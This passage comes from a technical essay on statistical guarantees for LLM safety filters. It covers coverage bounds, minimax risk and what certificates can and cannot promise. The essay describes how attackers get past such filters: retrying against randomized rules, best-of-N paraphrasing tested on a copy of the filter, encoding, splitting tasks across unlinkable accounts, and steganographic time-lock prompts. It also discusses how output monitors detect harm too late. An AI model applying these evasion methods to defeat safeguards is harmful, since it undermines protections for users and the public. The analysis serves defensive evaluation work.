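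This result was unavoidable for the single boxes, because some of the 10,000 prompts inside them already scored far below the threshold and were therefore counterexamples. The minimum scores were 0.07 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, against thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. The result confirms that the classifiers miss some toxic prompts, which ordinary testing had already shown. It provides little evidence about whether small changes to a correctly flagged prompt could get past the filter.

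Kezins and colleagues also fitted Gaussian distributions to the activations and calculated the share of the fitted distribution that scores above the threshold, which they call the coverage. The table compares it with results on 100 toxic and 100 benign prompts. The lower threshold is the highest one at which the classifier caught all 100 toxic prompts. For Llama, it was the same as the usual threshold.

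| Classifier | Toxic prompts caught | False alarms | Coverage | Coverage, lower threshold | False alarms, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85% | 25% | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 3% | 80% | 80% | 3% |
| BERT | 86% | 6% | 55% | 100% | 59% |

The coverage differs considerably from the measured detection rate. For GPT-2 the coverage is higher, so it isn't a lower bound on detection. Coverage describes a Gaussian approximation of the toxic prompts, which may fit poorly. BERT reaches 100% coverage only at a threshold that blocks 59% of benign prompts.

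Coverage also depends heavily on the Gaussian shape. For a single Gaussian, 90% coverage means the threshold is 1.28 standard deviations below the average score. But another distribution with the same average and standard deviation could have up to 38% of prompts below that threshold, so a worst-case bound based on those two quantities alone would guarantee a detection rate of only 62%. A minimax risk classifier uses this kind of worst-case bound, so its guarantees are usually weaker but don't depend on the fitted shape.

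Both kinds of region are built from known toxic prompts, so they give no guarantee for harms missing from the sample, such as help with weapons. Even new prompts of the same kind often fall outside the regions. A box built for Llama from 9,900 toxic prompts contained only 23% of 100 held-out prompts, and using several boxes raised this to at most 28%. Llama was the most accurate of the three classifiers but had the most widely scattered activations.

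The proof also covers only the last layer, not the earlier ones that turn text into activations. Even if a box had no counterexamples, an attacker would only need a rewording whose activations fall outside it.

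## Does the guarantee survive an attacker who adapts?

The minimax bound holds even against an attacker who knows everything about the filter, as long as the attack distribution q stays in U. This is because, in the definition of R̄, the builder fixes the rule before the worst distribution in U is chosen. In the worst case, seeing the rule first doesn't help the attacker, because one who had to commit to a distribution in advance could force the same error.

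But R̄ is an average over requests that each arrive once. An attacker can also resend a request, try many wordings of it, or split it into parts.

### Resending the same text

R̄ applies to a rule that may decide at random. In the earlier example of a detector with scores from −1 to 1, the safer rule had only a 75% chance of blocking a harmful request that scored 0.5. Someone who sent that request five times would get it through at least once with probability 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%.

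In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the name "Nag Factor" for the advantage an attacker gains by retrying against a randomized classifier. If the classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N, whereas a deterministic classifier always gives the same input the same label. In their tests, an image classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each image did worse against repeated attempts than a version that used the same noise every time. But removing randomness can also weaken a defence. Another defence's accuracy under a standard attack fell from 88% to 67% when it used a single fixed noise pattern.

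A filter could compute its coin toss from the text and a secret key, so that resending the same request would always get the same answer. But an attacker could get a new toss by changing a comma. The deterministic rule avoids this problem but needs its own bound.

### Trying many wordings

If the filter misses 1% of attempts and the attempts are independent, at least one of 100 attempts gets through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This assumes that every request is equally likely to get through. If some requests are more likely to get through than others, the same 1% average can produce very different results.

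| How the 1% average arises | Success within 100 tries |
|---|---|
| 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do | 1% |
| The chance varies between requests (a Beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9) | 22% |
| Every request has a 1% chance on every try | 63% |
| Every request has one wording in 100 that gets through, and the attacker tries all 100 | 100% |

The Beta row uses a model from Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that each request has its own chance of success per try and that these chances follow a Beta distribution. For large N,

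success within N tries ≈ 1 − cN^(−α),

where c depends on α and β. When α is small, many requests almost never get through, so success rises slowly. In the table's example, even 10,000 tries would succeed for only about half the requests.

In tests against language models, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. Their predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a filter's single-try miss rate could fail to show which attack is more dangerous. However, their formula can't certify a filter's success rate against repeated attacks, because its forecasts assume a Beta distribution.

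A cruder limit does not need this assumption. If B bounds the miss rate for each try, the chance that at least one of k tries gets through is at most kB, even if the tries depend on one another. For the flag, B is 4.9%, so the limit is about 25% for five tries. From 21 tries onwards it exceeds 100% and is no longer useful. The limit also requires each try to have a distribution in the uncertainty set for harmful requests.

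Attackers who have a copy of the filter can test paraphrases on it and send only the best one, so the operator sees one attempt per request. If each paraphrase independently has a 5% chance of escaping the flag, sending the first one leaves detection at 95%, just above the 94.3% needed to keep q in U. Sending the better of two lowers detection to about 90%, which takes q out of U, and sending the best of 20 lowers it to 36%.

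Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out how this kind of selection changes a distribution, although they study choosing among a model's answers. Applied to rewording, let F(y) be the probability that a random draw is at most as evasive as wording y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is less evasive. If no two wordings tie, the attacker sends y with probability

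F(y)^k − F⁻(y)^k.

A lemma in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) implies that selection can make a wording at most k times as likely as it was before.

Beirami and colleagues also bound the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much one distribution differs from another, by ln k − (k − 1)/k, which is 3.6 for k = 100. It is better to model the best-of-k selection directly than to put every distribution within that divergence into U. Choosing the best of 100 independent draws can raise a 1% miss rate to at most 63%, whereas the divergence-based set would allow it to rise to 87%.

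If the set is built from the worst member of S(x), the guarantee holds whichever member of S(x) the attacker chooses and, if the filter is deterministic, however many times they try. It does not cover anything outside S(x). Thapliyal reports that a state-space filter that did well in fixed tests failed on 93% to 100% of direct requests when attackers used its scores or weights to replace words.

### What counts as a rewording?

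Rephrased attacks may replace words that matter to the meaning, so someone has to decide which rephrasings still make the same request. They can use human judgment, language models or embedding distances, but an attacker isn't limited to the rephrasings these methods accept.

A certificate also depends on the model behind the filter. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that encrypting a forbidden text leaves it just as harmful to someone who can decrypt it. By the same reasoning, an encoded request belongs in S(x) if the model can decode it. Switching to a more capable model could therefore enlarge S(x) and invalidate a certificate, even if the filter stays the same.

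The correct label may also be uncertain. Suppose a company forbids help with breaking into networks but doesn't say whether users may test their own. If two readings of the policy disagree on a share D of requests, a filter can agree with only one reading on each of them. Its error rates under the two readings add up to at least D, so under at least one reading its error rate is at least D/2. Anahtarci (2026) proves in *NL-PAC* that more labels can't lower this minimum if they don't reveal which reading the company meant.

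R̄ measures error against the labels in the sample. If the labellers followed one reading and the company meant the other, the labels are wrong wherever the readings disagree, and the error could be as high as R̄ + D, where D is the rate of disagreement. Attackers can choose wordings on which the readings disagree, so D measured on ordinary traffic may be too low.

Anahtarci measured this kind of ambiguity in a small language model, Qwen 2.5-3B, that labelled comments as toxic or safe. A comment counted as ambiguous if the model gave each label a probability of at least 20%. Of 100 comments, 29 were ambiguous, which gave an error floor of 8.4% at 90% confidence. With a paraphrased instruction, the floor was zero because the model put nearly all the probability on one label. The floor therefore applies to one model with one instruction, and a floor of zero doesn't show that the policy is clear.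 Two candidate readings that Anahtarci wrote out also failed a condition for applying the floor to them, so the test provides little evidence of how people would interpret the policy.

### Splitting a task into harmless parts

The attacks considered so far replace a harmful request with another harmful one. An attacker can instead ask for several pieces of help that are harmless on their own and combine the answers. The correct label for each request is then benign, so a filter with no errors would pass them all. R̄ could be zero even though the attacker got all the help they wanted.

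*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) splits 253 harmful tasks for AI agents into an average of six parts each, and uses three guard models to check whether the parts look benign on their own. This kind of attack needs some expertise because, as Glukhov and colleagues note, the attacker has to know which pieces to request and how to put them together.

A filter could remember earlier requests and block the one that completes a harmful set. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who spread the parts over accounts that the service can't connect. If benign users ask for the same parts from similar new accounts, the filter can't tell the two groups apart. A filter that blocks at most 1% of such benign requests would then block each attack request at most 1% of the time, so all six parts would get through at least 94% of the time.

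If attackers can't retry, the service can do better when benign users usually have established accounts, because it can treat new accounts with more suspicion. But Sun and colleagues prove that if attackers can retry, their success rate approaches 100% at any fixed low rate of false blocks, even against an ideal defender who knows exactly what each answer contributes to the harmful task.

They also tested ten defences on 91 tasks, allowing at most 1% false blocks on benign requests for the same parts and 0.5% on unrelated traffic. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. On unseen kinds of task, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded within two.

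### What theory rules out

Several impossibility results concern filtering in general, but their assumptions leave room for a useful certificate.

Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is forbidden. Since a request can contain a program, no filter can judge every request correctly. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and input length. For such a system, a complete table of correct answers exists in principle, though nobody could write it down.

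Their other theorem covers texts of bounded length, but only for filters that check outputs. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible encoding a user describes, that the user may know how to decode the result, and that the filter has no access to the encoding. Any permitted output could then be an encoded forbidden text, so a consistent filter must allow everything or nothing. The theorem doesn't apply to filters that also check the user's instructions, and Glukhov and colleagues say it gives no impossibility result for input filtering.

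In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that an attacker can hide harmful requests in prompts that a filter much faster than the model can't tell from innocent ones. The proof uses a specially built model and assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel, but their maker can solve them quickly using a secret. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a puzzle's solution, then uses the encrypted text, which looks like random bits, to make the random word choices in an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle and follows the request.

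Such a filter would block disguised requests at almost the same rate as harmless prompts. If it had a false-alarm rate of 2%, it would therefore miss about 98% of the disguised requests.

The theorem shows that models of this kind can exist, though Ball and colleagues accept that the one they construct may be contrived. It doesn't show that ordinary models can decode such prompts, and it doesn't rule out filters that use as much computation as the model or have access to its internals. Further theorems cover slower filters, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key. A similar result for output filters requires both the model and the standard of harm to be specially constructed.

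All of this is consistent with the minimax bound. If S(x) includes everything the model can decode, a correct certificate for such a filter would have to report a miss rate near 100%. Restricting S(x) to texts that a person would recognize as the same request could allow a low certified miss rate, but the certificate wouldn't cover the disguised prompts.

### Replies available to a builder

A builder can certify against a narrower threat. For example, a certificate could cover English requests reworded by any of ten named programs, with up to 20 versions from each program. The builder would test all 200 versions of each fresh harmful request and count the request as missed if any version got through. If the filter missed none of 59 requests, the builder could claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate was at most 5%. That limit would apply only to requests from the same source and to attackers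 who used only those programs and took no more than 20 versions from each.

As an extreme option, Glukhov and colleagues suggest accepting only inputs from an approved list. The provider could then check everything in advance, but the model would be much less useful.

Limiting an attacker's attempts reduces the number of test requests needed to certify the filter. The chance that any attempt succeeds is at most the number of tries times the miss rate per try. Using only this bound, keeping that chance below 10% over 100 tries requires a miss rate below 0.1%, which takes about 3,000 harmful requests with no misses to support at 95% confidence. With a maximum of five tries, the miss rate can be 2%, and 149 requests with no misses are enough. But someone with 20 accounts would again have 100 tries, so Sun and colleagues recommend linking accounts reliably or making new ones costly. Limits on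 attempts also don't stop attackers who test their wordings on a copy of the filter.

Checking the model's responses can catch requests that looked harmless. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 conversations with AI agents. Monitors that judged the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.95 on tasks split into parts. All the monitors were poor at identifying when those tasks became harmful, so an alarm could come too late to prevent harm. Each task also took place within one conversation, whereas an attacker could spread the parts over several accounts.

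If the filter is certified to miss at most 26.9% of harmful requests and an output check misses at most 10%, the two together miss at most 10%. Multiplying the rates to get 2.7% would be valid only if the filter's and the check's mistakes were independent, and an attacker would look for requests that fool both.

Finally, the builder can re-estimate U at regular intervals. If each monthly estimate has a 95% guarantee, there is up to a 60% chance that at least one of the year's 12 sets fails to contain the distribution it should cover. Dividing δ by 12 restores 95% confidence for the whole year. For the flag, with 10,000 fresh requests each month, this raises λ from 0.027 to 0.035 and the bound from 4.4% to 4.8%. Labelling those requests is a much greater burden than the looser bound. The builder also needs a new set whenever the company changes the model or rewrites its policy.
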